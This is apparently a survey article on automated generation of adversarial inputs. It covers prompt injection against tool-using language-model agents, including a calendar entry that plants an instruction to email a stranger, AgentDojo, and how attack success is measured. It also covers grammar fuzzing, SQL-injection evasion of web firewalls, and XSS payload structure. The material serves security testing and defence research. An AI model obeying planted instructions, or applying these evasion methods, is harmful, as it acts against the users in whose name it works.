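# Automated generation of adversarial inputs to language models and tool-using systems

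## What an adversarial input is and what it takes to generate one

An adversarial input is text or other input designed to make a system act against the intent of its operator or user. In a system that runs on a language model, such an input might make a chatbot give instructions its developer trained it to withhold, or make an email assistant forward a user's messages to a stranger. Testers want to find these inputs before attackers do. Skilled people can write them by hand, but their time is expensive, so generators now do much of the work. Generators are programs, and more recently other language models, that propose many candidate inputs and test them.

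The method is older than language models. In 1990 Barton Miller and colleagues ran Unix command-line programs on streams of random characters and noted which ones crashed or hung. Running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures has been called fuzzing ever since. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues applied a similar idea to chatbots. They used one language model to write test questions for another and a classifier to detect offensive answers.

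*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) says that humans devise most of the best attacks in computer security, and that automation takes over only when finding an attack reduces to a fairly simple search, as in fuzzing. According to the paper, attacks on language models had not reached that point in 2025, because expert humans routinely found attacks that automated methods missed. That has since shifted, and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks reused from a public contest for human attackers now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, while a swarm of cooperating attacker agents succeeded at least some of the time against every model tested.

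### One sequence of text

A language model processes its input as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or part of a word. In a chat application, that input can include the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the earlier turns of the conversation, and any tool results. Software combines these parts using a chat template, which puts a marker in front of each part to show its role and then joins them end to end. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, point out that only the markers separate the parts. Nothing in the model's architecture separates them, and a stranger's email goes through the same computations as the operator's rules.

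An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop and acts on their results. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps of this loop. The model receives the prompts and writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Some agents also search a document store or reason at length before they act. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) lists eight possible stages, including planning and a final check of the agent's own output, both of which simple tool-calling agents skip.

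Suppose a user asks an assistant who else is coming to a networking event. The model calls the calendar tool, and the tool returns the entry: a date, some guests, and a description that the sender of the invitation wrote. In the description sits a line asking for an email with a friendly greeting to an address the user has never mentioned. On its next pass the model has the user's question, the guest list and that line in front of it, all in one sequence. If it names the guests and stops, the attack has failed. If it calls the email tool with that address, the attack has worked, and somebody receives a greeting that the user never asked anyone to send. (Hofer and colleagues used a case much like this one.)

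The calendar program that stores the entry does not have this problem because it is a parsed target, a program that reads its input by fixed formal rules, like a database, a browser or a compiler. Its rules make the description a string to store and display, whatever instructions it contains. The assistant is a language-model target, so its response depends on how a model interprets the input. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary programs can offer a separate, isolated channel for each kind of input, while an agent keeps everything in a single context. Parsed targets can also treat data as instructions, as when a database executes part of a badly quoted name field. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), by staff of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls agent hijacking the latest form of that old problem. A known fix restores the boundary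 between instructions and data in the database, but whether language models allow an equivalent is disputed.

### Who writes the text and who bears the harm

In a jailbreak, the user writes the adversarial input to get content that the developer trained the model to refuse, and any harm falls on the public. In a direct prompt injection, the user also writes the input, but it works against the operator's instructions. For example, a customer gets a shop's assistant to drop the rule that limits it to questions about orders, and the shop bears the consequences. An indirect prompt injection, like the calendar line, comes from a third party who plants instructions in content that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The user has done nothing wrong and is usually the victim, because the agent acts with the user's accounts and in the user's name.

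Although tactics carry over between jailbreaks and prompt injections, Kurakin and colleagues treat the two as different problems because the adversary is in a different position. An attacker generating jailbreaks controls the whole user turn and wants particular content in the reply. In an indirect injection, the attacker controls only one field of one tool result, has to compete with a real user's request, and often needs the model to make a specific tool call with the right arguments. Of the 37 papers on injection attacks that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 17 dealt with direct injection and 20 with indirect injection.

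Even a harmless goal, such as getting an agent to email a greeting, is worth testing. A model can refuse a planted instruction because it came from the wrong place or because it asks for something plainly harmful, and a harmless goal tests whether the model refuses for the first reason. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already found in *AgentDojo* that injections rarely succeeded when the goal was abnormally sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. Kurakin and colleagues therefore deliberately gave their attackers harmless goals. In one of their scenarios, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to log vital signs in a health tracker. A model that resists this instruction does so without relying on knowledge of what attacks usually look like. Kurakin and colleagues add that steps which look innocent individually can add up to a harmful action.

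### The five parts of a generator

Every generator has a space of inputs to draw from, a way of proposing candidates, a feedback signal, an oracle and a budget.

The space is everything the attacker could write in the field open to them, here the description. Hofer and colleagues write the model's whole input as $x = C(x_{\text{fixed}}, x_{\text{adv}})$. The fixed part holds the system prompt, the user's question and the tool definitions. The attacker's text is $x_{\text{adv}}$, and the function $C$ embeds it in the content that the agent retrieves. In one attack, they limited $x_{\text{adv}}$ to thirty free tokens around a fixed statement of the goal, and allowed only printable ASCII characters so that the text would survive the data formats on its way to the model. That still leaves far too many candidates to try them all. If each of the thirty positions could take any of 10,000 tokens,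 there would be $10^{120}$.

So the way a generator proposes candidates matters a good deal. The simplest way is by chance, and Hofer and colleagues used random tokens around the goal as a baseline. A generator can also alter a candidate that came close, which is called mutation, or use an attacker model, a language model that writes candidates, to reword the calendar line.

A generator needs a feedback signal, which is the information from one attempt that it uses to choose the next. "No email went out" is feedback, but nearly all early attempts fail, so it doesn't show which ones came close. Kurakin and colleagues give partial credit instead. Calling the right tool earns 0.4 points, and the other 0.6 are divided equally among the arguments. A tenth of each argument's share is for naming it, and the rest is for its value. An email call has a recipient, a subject and a body, worth 0.2 each.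 If the recipient and subject are right and the body matches the wanted text by half (on a measure that compares the characters in the two strings), the attempt scores 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.11 = 0.91, which indicates that the candidate is worth refining.

The oracle is the procedure that decides whether an attempt caused a failure. Kurakin and colleagues use the same score for this, and count an attempt as successful only if it scores above 0.99. For the calendar line, the oracle could be a short program that checks the outbox, or a judge, which is a language model that reads the exchange and gives a verdict. The oracle can differ from the feedback that guides the search. In one of their searches, Hofer and colleagues use a judge's scores from 1 to 10 as feedback, then use a program to decide whether the attempt succeeded.

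The last part is the budget, which varies enormously between papers. The thirty-token attack ran for 800 steps and tried 256 candidates at each, or about 205,000 for one injection. Kurakin and colleagues allowed 320 evaluations per scenario, shared among sixteen agents. These figures are less comparable than they look, because the larger one counts trials on a small model running on the researchers' own hardware, where a query costs almost nothing and nobody is watching for suspicious traffic. Nasr and colleagues would rather not cap the attacker's computation when testing whether a defence works. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours is not secure in any strong sense.

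The attacker's access to the target limits what feedback they can use. White-box access includes the model's weights and its gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would shift the output. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers who see only the final text from those who also see the probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens. Of the 37 papers that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 28 assumed black-box access. Attackers also differ in what they know about the situation. An attacker who knows that the user will ask about the networking event can fit the planted line to that question. Otherwise, the attacker must find a line that works whatever the user asks, a variant that Hofer and colleagues call task-universal.

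### AgentDojo

Much of the work on agents uses AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs. It simulates four domains: Workspace (email, calendar and cloud files), Slack, Travel and Banking. Each domain has a state, such as an inbox and a calendar with made-up entries, and tools that read or change it. A user task is an ordinary request, and an injection task is an attacker's goal. Certain fields in the state are placeholders for a generator's text, which is inserted before the agent starts work.

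One test case pairs a user task with an injection task from the same domain. After the agent finishes, one program checks whether it did what the user asked, based on its answer and the state before and after the run. Another program checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. In the calendar case, it would look for a sent message with the right recipient. The checks give three figures for an agent: how many user tasks it solves with no attack present, how many it solves correctly under attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal.

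The first version of AgentDojo paired each of its 97 user tasks with every injection task in the same domain. There were 27 injection tasks, which gave 629 cases. *SecOPD* (2026) lists 949 cases for version 1.2.1, with 560 in Workspace, 144 in Banking, 140 in Travel and 105 in Slack. Only Workspace grew, from 240 cases. Part of that growth probably comes from *AgentDojo-Inspect*, an offshoot by the US standards institute NIST that added Workspace tasks on mass data theft, which later went into the main version.

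This affects how to read a pooled result. Hofer and colleagues found that a bare statement of the attacker's goal worked against a small open model about 25% of the time in Slack, 20% in Banking, and almost never in Workspace or Travel. The pooled rate is about 9% when weighted by the original case counts and about 6% when weighted by the later ones. This assumes that the new Workspace tasks are as hard for the attacker as the old ones. If they are, updating the test lowers the pooled rate by about a third without any change to the agent.

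Debenedetti and colleagues left the placeholders open to any text because they expected fixed attacks to become less effective over time, and they soon did. When CAISI's staff tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of Workspace cases, while new attacks that red-teamers developed against that model succeeded in 81%.

### Counting successes

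The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test scenarios in which an attack succeeds. ASR@k allows k attempts per scenario and counts the scenario as broken if any of them works. Models give varying answers to the same input, so k matters even if the attacker merely repeats one text. *The Great Pretender* (2026) sets out the usual statistical picture: each scenario i has its own probability $p_i$ that a single attempt succeeds, and attempts are independent. Over n scenarios the expected rate is then

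$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-(1-p_i)^k\right).$$

In a hypothetical set of ten scenarios, the planted line works half the time in two of them, 10% of the time in three, and never in the other five. The middle column of the table shows how ASR@k grows with k for this set, and the right-hand column shows the same for ten scenarios where the line has a 13% chance of working in each.

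| Attempts per scenario (k) | Uneven scenarios | Equal scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% |
| 5 | 32% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 75% |
| 25 | 48% | 97% |

The uneven set can never pass 50%, no matter how many attempts the attacker makes. A single-attempt ASR therefore doesn't determine what happens over many attempts, and in real tests the chance of success does seem to vary between cases. When CAISI's staff repeated attacks for five injection tasks 25 times each, the average ASR rose from 57% to 80%. If every case had the same 57% chance on each attempt, 25 attempts would have broken practically all of them. Hofer and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-5 with nearly the same ASR, 4.5% and 4.7%. They counted a pair of tasks as broken if any of four independent runs succeeded. By that measure, the attack fitted to each task broke about 14% of the pairs, and the task-universal attack broke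 30%.

Repetition is also the least effective way to use extra attempts. An adaptive attacker changes its inputs in response to the particular target and learns from each failure, so the formula's assumption that attempts are independent no longer holds. Kurakin and colleagues tested adaptive attackers against Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest frontier model, with the defences outside the model switched off. Their strongest attacker broke 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within the full 320.

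Papers also use different denominators for attack success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which covers a large public competition, divides successful attacks by the number of chats and reports rates of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's rate represents about 60 successes in 12,000 chats. The share of scenarios broken could be many times higher, because one success is enough to break a scenario even if hundreds of other chats fail.

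## Generating attack inputs from a grammar when the target has a parser

Random characters crashed some Unix programs in 1990, but they do little to a database or a compiler, which handles its input in stages. A lexer splits the text into words and symbols, a parser checks that these fit together, and the program evaluates the text only after both steps. The parser rejects nearly all random text, so a tester sees the same few syntax errors and rarely reaches the code behind the parser. Testers usually solve this with a grammar, a set of rules that a generator follows to build text the parser accepts.

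### A grammar for hotel searches

A context-free grammar has two kinds of symbol. Terminals appear in the finished text, like the word `AND`. Nonterminals stand for parts still to fill in, like "a condition". Each rule lists what may replace one nonterminal, and "context-free" means that the surrounding text makes no difference to the choice. A derivation begins with a start symbol $S$ and applies rules until only terminals remain. If $\Rightarrow^{*}$ means "becomes, after some number of replacements", the language of a grammar $G$ is

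$$L(G)=\{\,w : S \Rightarrow^{*} w \text{ and } w \text{ contains only terminals}\,\}.$$

Suppose a hotel site filters its rooms with database conditions on the number of stars and beds. Five grammar rules are enough for simple conditions. A vertical bar separates alternatives, and terminals are in quotation marks.

```
condition ::= test | test joiner condition
test      ::= column "=" number | "(" condition ")"
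joiner    ::= "AND" | "OR"
column    ::= "stars" | "beds"
number    ::= "1" | "2" | "3"
```

Deriving the string `stars = 3 AND beds = 2` starts with replacing `condition` with `test joiner condition`. The test then becomes `stars = 3`, the joiner becomes `AND`, and the remaining condition becomes a single test, `beds = 2`. A parse tree records these steps, with the condition at the top and three branches for the test, the joiner and the inner condition. Its leaves, read from left to right, form the string.

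Even this grammar produces a great many strings. Let the depth of a tree be the largest number of rules on any path from the top to a leaf, so that `stars = 3` has depth 3 (condition, test, column). Write $C_d$ for the number of conditions of depth at most $d$, and $T_d$ for the number of tests. A test is either one of the six plain ones or a condition in brackets. A condition is a test alone, or a test followed by one of two joiners and another condition. So

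$$T_d = 6 + C_{d-1}, \qquad C_d = T_{d-1}\,(1 + 2\,C_{d-1}),$$

starting from $T_2 = 6$ and $C_2 = 0$. That gives 6 conditions at depth 3, 78 at depth 4, 1,884 at depth 5 and 316,596 at depth 6. At depth 7 there are about 1.2 billion. (Every string here has only one parse tree, so counting trees also counts strings.)

A parser for this language accepts exactly these strings and rejects everything else:

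| String | Parser | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `stars = 3 AND beds = 2` | accepts | derived above |
| `( stars = 1 OR beds = 2 )` | accepts | a condition in brackets is a test |
| `stars = AND 3` | rejects | only a number can follow the equals sign |
| `( stars = 3` | rejects | the bracket never closes |
| `stars = 3 beds = 2` | rejects | no joiner between the tests |

The grammar has ten terminals. Fewer than one in 100,000 random sequences of seven terminals would be a valid condition, and random characters would be valid far less often. Every derivation from the grammar is valid, and can be stranger than anything a person would type. *Language Based Fuzzing* (Zeller, 2021) shows one such arithmetic expression, with deeply nested brackets and long runs of plus and minus signs that an interpreter has to process.

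A tester can also roughly measure progress by rule coverage, the share of a grammar's alternatives that the tests have used at least once. The hotel grammar has eleven alternatives, and `stars = 3 AND beds = 2` uses eight of them. The other accepted string in the table uses the remaining three (brackets, `OR` and the number 1), so two strings reach full coverage. Full coverage can still miss combinations of alternatives. For example, neither string puts an `AND` next to a bracketed `OR`. A tester who cares about such combinations needs a covering array, the subject of the next section.

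A grammar also makes mutation easier, because replacing any subtree of a parse tree with another subtree for the same nonterminal produces a string that is still in the language. Replacing `beds = 2` with `( stars = 1 OR beds = 2 )` in the derived string gives a longer valid condition, while randomly changing one character would probably make the condition invalid.

### Using the target's own code

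Random derivation ignores what the target does with each input. Godefroid, Levin and Molnar (2008), in *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing*, use the target's code to choose the next input. They record a run of the program on a well-formed input and collect the constraints that the program's checks place on that input. Then they negate the constraints one by one, each time using a solver to find an input that satisfies the changed set and sends the program down a different path.

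When the target has a complicated parser, most of those paths end inside it. Suppose the program has read `stars = 3 AND beds = 2`, and one constraint is that the eleventh character is an A. Negating that constraint allows any other character in that position, and almost all of the resulting strings are syntax errors. Godefroid, Kiezun and Levin (2008), in *Grammar-based Whitebox Fuzzing*, therefore put the constraints on the grammar's terminals and had the solver return only strings that the grammar can derive. Here, the negated constraint would be that the joiner is not `AND`, so the solver would return a condition with `OR`. In tests on Internet Explorer 7's JavaScript interpreter, the method covered 81% of the code-generation module, compared with 53% for ordinary whitebox fuzzing, and used a third as many tests.

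### Learning what gets past a firewall

People who test somebody else's product usually don't have its code. *A Machine Learning-Driven Evolutionary Approach for Testing Web Application Firewalls* (Appelt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) deals with a target where the tester learns only whether each attempt was blocked. A web application firewall inspects each request to a website and blocks those that look like attacks, usually by comparing them with a list of text patterns. The attacks in this paper are SQL injections, in which a user submits database code in an ordinary field and a careless website pastes it into its own query. The firewall and the database process the same text by different rules, so an attack gets through when it is valid SQL that matches none of the firewall's patterns.

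Their method, ML-Driven, begins with a grammar of attacks. The researchers surveyed published SQL injections and wrote rules for three families of them, and for three places where the user's text can appear in a query: as a number, inside single quotes, or inside double quotes. The grammar has no loops, so every derivation ends. ML-Driven generates a first batch of attacks by random derivation, weighting each alternative by the number of rules below it so that larger branches of the grammar get more tests. The firewall then blocks each attack or lets it pass.

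All blocked attacks look equally bad at this point, so a search has little to guide it. ML-Driven uses the attacks' parse trees to estimate how promising each one is. It cuts each tree into slices, which are subtrees that hold some of the leaves but not all. (In the hotel example, `stars = 3` would be one slice and `AND` another.) It then records which slices each attack contains as a row of ones and zeros. A decision tree trained on these rows estimates the probability that an attack will pass. The decision tree also gives a path condition, such as "slice 3 is absent and slice 5 is present", which shows the slices the estimate depends on.

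ML-Driven then mutates the most promising attacks by replacing a slice in each with another derivation of the same nonterminal, as long as the change doesn't violate the path condition. It sends 4,000 of these mutants to the firewall, retrains the decision tree on the results, keeps the 500 attacks with the best estimates and repeats. It never splices two attacks together, because attacks written for numeric fields and attacks written for quoted fields come from incompatible rules.

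In the best version, ML-Driven E, only attacks with an estimated probability of at least 80% produce mutants. If $P(t)$ is the estimate for attack $t$ and $T$ is the set of attacks that qualify, $t$ gets

$$m_t = \frac{P(t)}{\sum_{x \in T} P(x)} \times 4000$$

mutants. If just two attacks qualify, at 0.95 and 0.85, they get about 2,111 and 1,889. If two hundred qualify, each gets around twenty. So the search digs deep around its few early successes and spreads out once it has many. Two earlier versions used fixed limits. The one that allowed up to 100 mutants at a time did better early in the search, the one that allowed 10 did better later, and the adaptive version beat both.

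Appelt and colleagues tested these methods on ModSecurity, a widely used open-source firewall, with nine input fields from three web applications. After 175 minutes, ML-Driven E had found about 1,000 distinct attacks per field that passed the firewall, roughly ten times as many as random derivation from the same grammar. A standard penetration-testing tool, sqlmap, ran about 3,270 tests per field, none of which passed. To succeed, an attack must also exploit a weakness in the application behind the firewall, and some of these inputs did so in two of the three applications.

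They also tested a commercial firewall at a financial institution. Attacks passed in 29 of 75 fields, averaging about 10,000 for each. The other 46 fields had formats too restrictive for any attack in the grammar. For instance, a card-number field that accepts only 16 to 19 digits cannot contain SQL.

In two fields with a limit of eight characters, the learned searches found about 30 passing attacks, fewer than the roughly 40 found by random derivation. The training data for those fields held 15 to 30 passing attacks and as many as 6,000 blocked ones. With so few passing attacks, a classifier can label everything "blocked" and still be right more than 99% of the time. ML-Driven seems to need a fair number of passing attacks to learn from before its estimates are worth the time they take.

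A thousand distinct attacks may all exploit the same gap in a firewall's patterns, so the number of attacks is a poor measure of how many gaps there are. Appelt and colleagues address this by counting path conditions, which an analyst can use to group the attacks and rewrite the faulty patterns. After ten generations, a single decision tree produced about 50 path conditions, while an ensemble of trees produced nearly 200 from a similar number of attacks. The number of path conditions therefore depends on both the learning algorithm and the firewall.

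### Mutations that keep the meaning

When ML-Driven swaps a slice, the result is still in the attack grammar, but it may be a different attack. Demetrio, Valenza and colleagues (2020), in *WAF-A-MoLE*, keep the attack the same and change only how it is written. They use seven mutations, which

- change the capitalisation of keywords
- replace white space with other white space
- insert comments
- rewrite existing comments
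- write a number in another notation
- swap an operator for an equivalent one
- add a clause that doesn't affect the truth of the condition.

Two of these could turn the hotel search's `stars = 3 AND beds = 2` into `stars = 3 aNd beds = 0x2`, which returns the same rooms.

For SQL, a tester can know in advance whether a mutation preserves an attack's meaning. Let $[\![q]\!]$ be the function that maps the contents of a database to the result of the query $q$. A mutation $m$ preserves meaning if $[\![m(q)]\!] = [\![q]\!]$ for every query $q$ it applies to. The tester can check each mutation against the definition of SQL, in which keywords are case-insensitive, comments have no effect, and `x AND TRUE` always has the same value as `x`. If each mutation preserves meaning, so does any sequence of them, so a search can apply hundreds without checking that it still has the same attack.

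Each equivalence must be correct, however. The operator `LIKE`, which matches text against a pattern, can replace `=` only where the value contains no wildcard characters. The argument also depends on a formal definition of what a query means. English has no such definition, so nobody can prove that a reworded prompt is equivalent to the original for a language model.

WAF-A-MoLE attacks machine-learning firewalls that return a confidence score between 0 and 1, so it doesn't need to build its own estimates. It keeps a queue of candidates ordered by score and mutates the lowest-scoring one, which the firewall rates least suspicious. A mutant joins the queue only if it scores lower than its parent, and the search stops when a score falls below the firewall's threshold.

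Demetrio and colleagues ran it on nine classifiers and report that it evaded all of them. Their baseline was the best result from 100 runs that applied the same mutations at random. The baseline evaded some of the simpler classifiers but failed against four that represent a query as a graph of its tokens. The same mutations evaded those four once the scores guided them. It is less clear how well this carries over to deployed products, because no maintainer would share training data and the researchers had to train classifiers on queries they had generated themselves. They also didn't test firewalls that combine machine learning with fixed patterns.

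### The cost of a grammar and the limits of syntax

Writing the grammar is slow and error-prone. Building knowledge of one target into a generator can be very effective, but little of that work transfers to the next target. According to *Fuzzing with Code Fragments* (2012), jsfunfuzz, a generator hardcoded for one JavaScript interpreter, found more than 1,000 defects in Mozilla's engine. The paper's own tool, LangFuzz, works from a context-free grammar and isn't tied to a particular program.

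Some methods don't need a written grammar. *Parser-Directed Fuzzing* (Mathis, Gopinath and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that tracks the comparisons a parser makes. When the parser rejects an input, the method changes the input to satisfy the comparison that failed, building valid text piece by piece. On five parsers, for formats from CSV to JavaScript, it covered more of the possible tokens than random or constraint-based generation, with far fewer tests than random fuzzing.

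Even a perfect grammar deals only with syntax. The condition `beds = 2` parses even if the table has no `beds` column, but the database then rejects the query at a later stage. Similarly, C requires a program to declare a variable before using it. No context-free grammar can enforce this rule for arbitrary names, because the names allowed at one point depend on earlier declarations.

Csmith, a 2011 generator that writes random C programs to test compilers, therefore enforces such requirements in ordinary code. It also avoids programs whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined, so if executables built from the same program by two compilers give different results, at least one compiler has a bug. Meeting these requirements takes a lot of code. Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin (2025), in *ELFUZZ*, put Csmith at 80,000 lines and consider it impractical to repeat such work for every target.

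### Language models as authors of generators

Language models have seen the documentation and sample files for most common formats in training, so they can supply some of this knowledge, but they are slow. In *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked models to propose mutations while the fuzzer AFL++ ran. AFL++ can test more than 3,000 inputs per second, far faster than a model can propose them. Lu and colleagues therefore ran the model as a separate service, and AFL++ used its own mutations whenever no suggestions from the model were waiting. They still name response time and throughput as the main obstacles.

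Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by using the model only before fuzzing starts. Their system, ELFuzz, has a model write the generator itself, as an ordinary Python program that needs no model when it runs. The process starts with a program that emits random text. In each round, the model produces 200 variants by

- rewriting some lines of a program
- finishing a program that ELFuzz has cut short
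- joining the start of one program to the end of another.

ELFuzz runs each variant, feeds 1,000 of its outputs to the target and records which parts of the target's code they reach. It keeps ten variants and repeats this for fifty rounds.

The choice of survivors turned out to matter more than any of the three ways of making variants. Suppose one generator writes only plain hotel conditions and another writes only bracketed ones. The first may reach more code in total, but only the second reaches the code that handles brackets, and a ranking by totals could throw it out. ELFuzz looks for the group of ten that covers the most code together. If $V$ is the pool of variants and $\mathcal{C}(F)$ is the set of code locations that generator $F$ reaches, it looks for

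$$E = \underset{S \subset V,\ |S| = 10}{\arg\max}\ \left|\bigcup_{F \in S} \mathcal{C}(F)\right|.$$

Finding the exact best group of variants takes too much computation, so the method uses a good approximation. When Chen and colleagues ranked variants by total coverage instead, the final generators covered 6.6% to 62.5% less code, depending on the target. Removing one of the ways of making variants reduced coverage by at most 26.2%.

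The researchers compared ELFuzz with four other generators, some of which used grammars written by experts, on seven programs of up to 1.8 million lines of code. In ten minutes, ELFuzz generated inputs that covered the most code on every program. Its largest lead over the runner-up was 434.8%, on cvc5, a tool that checks logical formulas. ELFuzz's generators also reflected some of the semantics of the input. The one for the SQLite database inserts rows into a table before it tries operations that need rows. The researchers also reintroduced old bugs into three programs and ran AFL++ on them. With ELFuzz's outputs as seeds, AFL++ triggered up to 216.7% more of these bugs than with other seeds. It also found five new bugs in cvc5 in 14 days. ELFuzz used CodeLlama-13B, a small open model, to write the generators, so a current model would probably write better ones.

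But the advantage depends on the format. For JSON and regular expressions, which have simple grammars, AFL++ reached similar coverage within 24 hours from any of the seeds. The comparisons also exclude the time ELFuzz takes to write a generator, which was up to two and a half days per program. On one XML library, ELFuzz's seeds reached three quarters of their total bug count in 30 minutes, while the next best took 78. Saving 48 minutes doesn't make up for days of preparation unless testers use the generator many times.

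ELFuzz also missed 16 of the reinserted bugs, six of them because its generators never produced some language feature, such as Python's `match` statement. Chen and colleagues expect more trouble with binary formats and with proprietary software with little public documentation, because a model has probably seen few examples of either.

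## Combinatorial coverage of input features

Combinatorial testing is meant to find bugs that rule coverage misses because they appear only when an input combines two features, and no test has both. A tester lists the features an input can have, then looks for a small set of tests in which every pair of features, or every group of three or four, occurs together at least once.

Testers call each feature a factor and call its possible values levels. The joiner in the hotel search is a factor with two levels, `AND` and `OR`. A failure that depends on the levels of $t$ factors together is a $t$-way interaction. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the 2-way example of a microwave oven whose controller fails when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes.

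A covering array is a table with a row for each test and a column for each factor. It has strength $t$ if, for every set of $t$ columns, each combination of their levels occurs in at least one row. If each factor has $v$ levels, each set of $t$ columns has $v^t$ combinations.

### Ten yes-or-no factors

Kuhn, Simos and Kacker (2019), in *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems*, give the example of a system with ten effects that can each be on or off. Testing every combination takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ tests. If the tester cares only about groups of three effects, there are $\binom{10}{3} = 120$ groups with $2^3 = 8$ settings each, or 960 three-way settings to cover.

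One test fixes all ten effects, so it covers one setting of each of the 120 groups. Covering all 960 settings therefore takes at least $960/120 = 8$ tests, and some overlap between tests is hard to avoid. The tutorial's array has 13 tests. Thirteen combinations picked at random would miss any given setting with probability $(7/8)^{13}$, or about 18%.

The tutorial's array is hard to check by eye, but an array for pairs is small enough to understand completely. Six tests cover every pair of ten factors, labelled A to J here:

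| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each factor is on in test 1 and in two of the other five tests, and no two factors have the same two. The six tests therefore cover all four on-off combinations of any two factors. Both factors are on in test 1. Because their other tests differ, each is on in a test where the other is off. Together they use at most four of tests 2 to 6, so both are off in at least one test. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) give the general limit in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*. $N$ tests can cover every pair among at most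 $\binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2 \rceil}$ yes-or-no factors, which is 10 for six tests and 4 for five.

The number of tests grows roughly as $v^t \log k$ for $k$ factors with $v$ levels each at strength $t$, so it rises slowly as factors are added but quickly as strength increases. A panel of 34 switches has about 17 billion settings, yet 33 tests cover every combination of settings for any three switches, and 85 do so for any four. When some levels can't occur together, finding the smallest array is NP-hard even for pairs of yes-or-no factors, so no known method is fast in every case. Tools such as NIST's ACTS therefore produce arrays that are small but perhaps not the smallest.

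### How many factors a software fault needs

An array of strength 3 is certain to expose a fault only if three or fewer factors trigger it, so the method's usefulness depends on how many factors trigger real faults. Kuhn and colleagues gathered evidence on this from several kinds of software. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 had reports detailed enough to show what triggered the failure. Testing all pairs of settings would have caught 97% of these, and the most complex needed four conditions. In early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of documented failures, and none needed more than six.

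NIST's *Our Research Program* gives the same maximum of six interacting factors across thousands of failure reports. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite studies in which testing pairs of factors alone can catch anywhere from 50% to 97% of failures.

All of this evidence comes from failures that someone observed and explained. A fault that needs eight conditions at once would rarely appear in such records, so the data probably understate how many complex faults exist. This matters more in security than elsewhere because attackers deliberately search for rare combinations.

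A plausible reason for the pattern is that programs branch on conditions such as "altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2", most of which involve few variables. Kuhn, Simos and Kacker examined 7,685 branch conditions in avionics software and found that the number of variables per condition was distributed much like the number of factors per fault in untested software.

They also describe a direct check on a web standard for how browsers handle events such as clicks. NIST had already tested every combination of a fixed set of values, which took 36,626 tests. An array of strength 2 found 27 failures with 702 tests. Strength 3 nearly doubled the number of tests and still found 27, but strength 4 found all 72 known failures with 1,818 tests, under 5% of the original number. A tester who stopped at strength 3 because it found nothing new would have missed 45 failures.

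### Cross-site scripting

Text has no obvious levels, unlike a switch, so Kuhn and colleagues' tutorial uses properties of the text as factors. For a find-and-replace function, these include the length of the search string, the number of blanks and whether the string occurs in the file. The properties have 2,592 combinations, and 19 tests cover every pair of values. The example comes from a real vulnerability, in which a one-character search string and a one-character replacement together caused a memory error.

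Attack strings can have factors too. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker gets a website to include text in a page that a visitor's browser then runs as code. In 2014, Garn, Kapsalis and colleagues, in *On the Applicability of Combinatorial Testing to Web Application Security Testing*, divided an attack string into eleven slots. Six hold working parts:

- an opening tag
- characters that end whatever the page had before the string
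- an event handler, which makes code run when something happens on the page
- the code itself
- characters that end the code
- a closing tag.

The other five slots hold white space between these parts. The slots together amount to a grammar with no loops, in which each slot is a factor and its possible fillings are the levels.

*Combinatorial Security Testing* (Simos, 2015) gives 23 possible values for the code, 15 for the opening tag, 14, 11, 9 and 3 for the other working parts, and 3 for each white space. These combine into about 349 million strings. An array of strength 2 needs only 345, which is the minimum because each of the $23 \times 15 = 345$ pairs of code and opening tag needs its own string. Strength 3 took 4,876 strings and strength 4 took 53,707, both about 1% above the minimum for that strength.

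Garn and colleagues used two penetration-testing tools, Burp Suite and ZAP, to send these strings to input fields in five deliberately vulnerable web applications. They counted each field once per security setting, which gave 20 cases each at strengths 2 and 3 and 18 at strength 4. At strengths 2 and 3, both tools flagged at least one successful string in 16 of the 20 cases. At strength 4, ZAP flagged no successful string in four cases, and Burp Suite flagged none in two.

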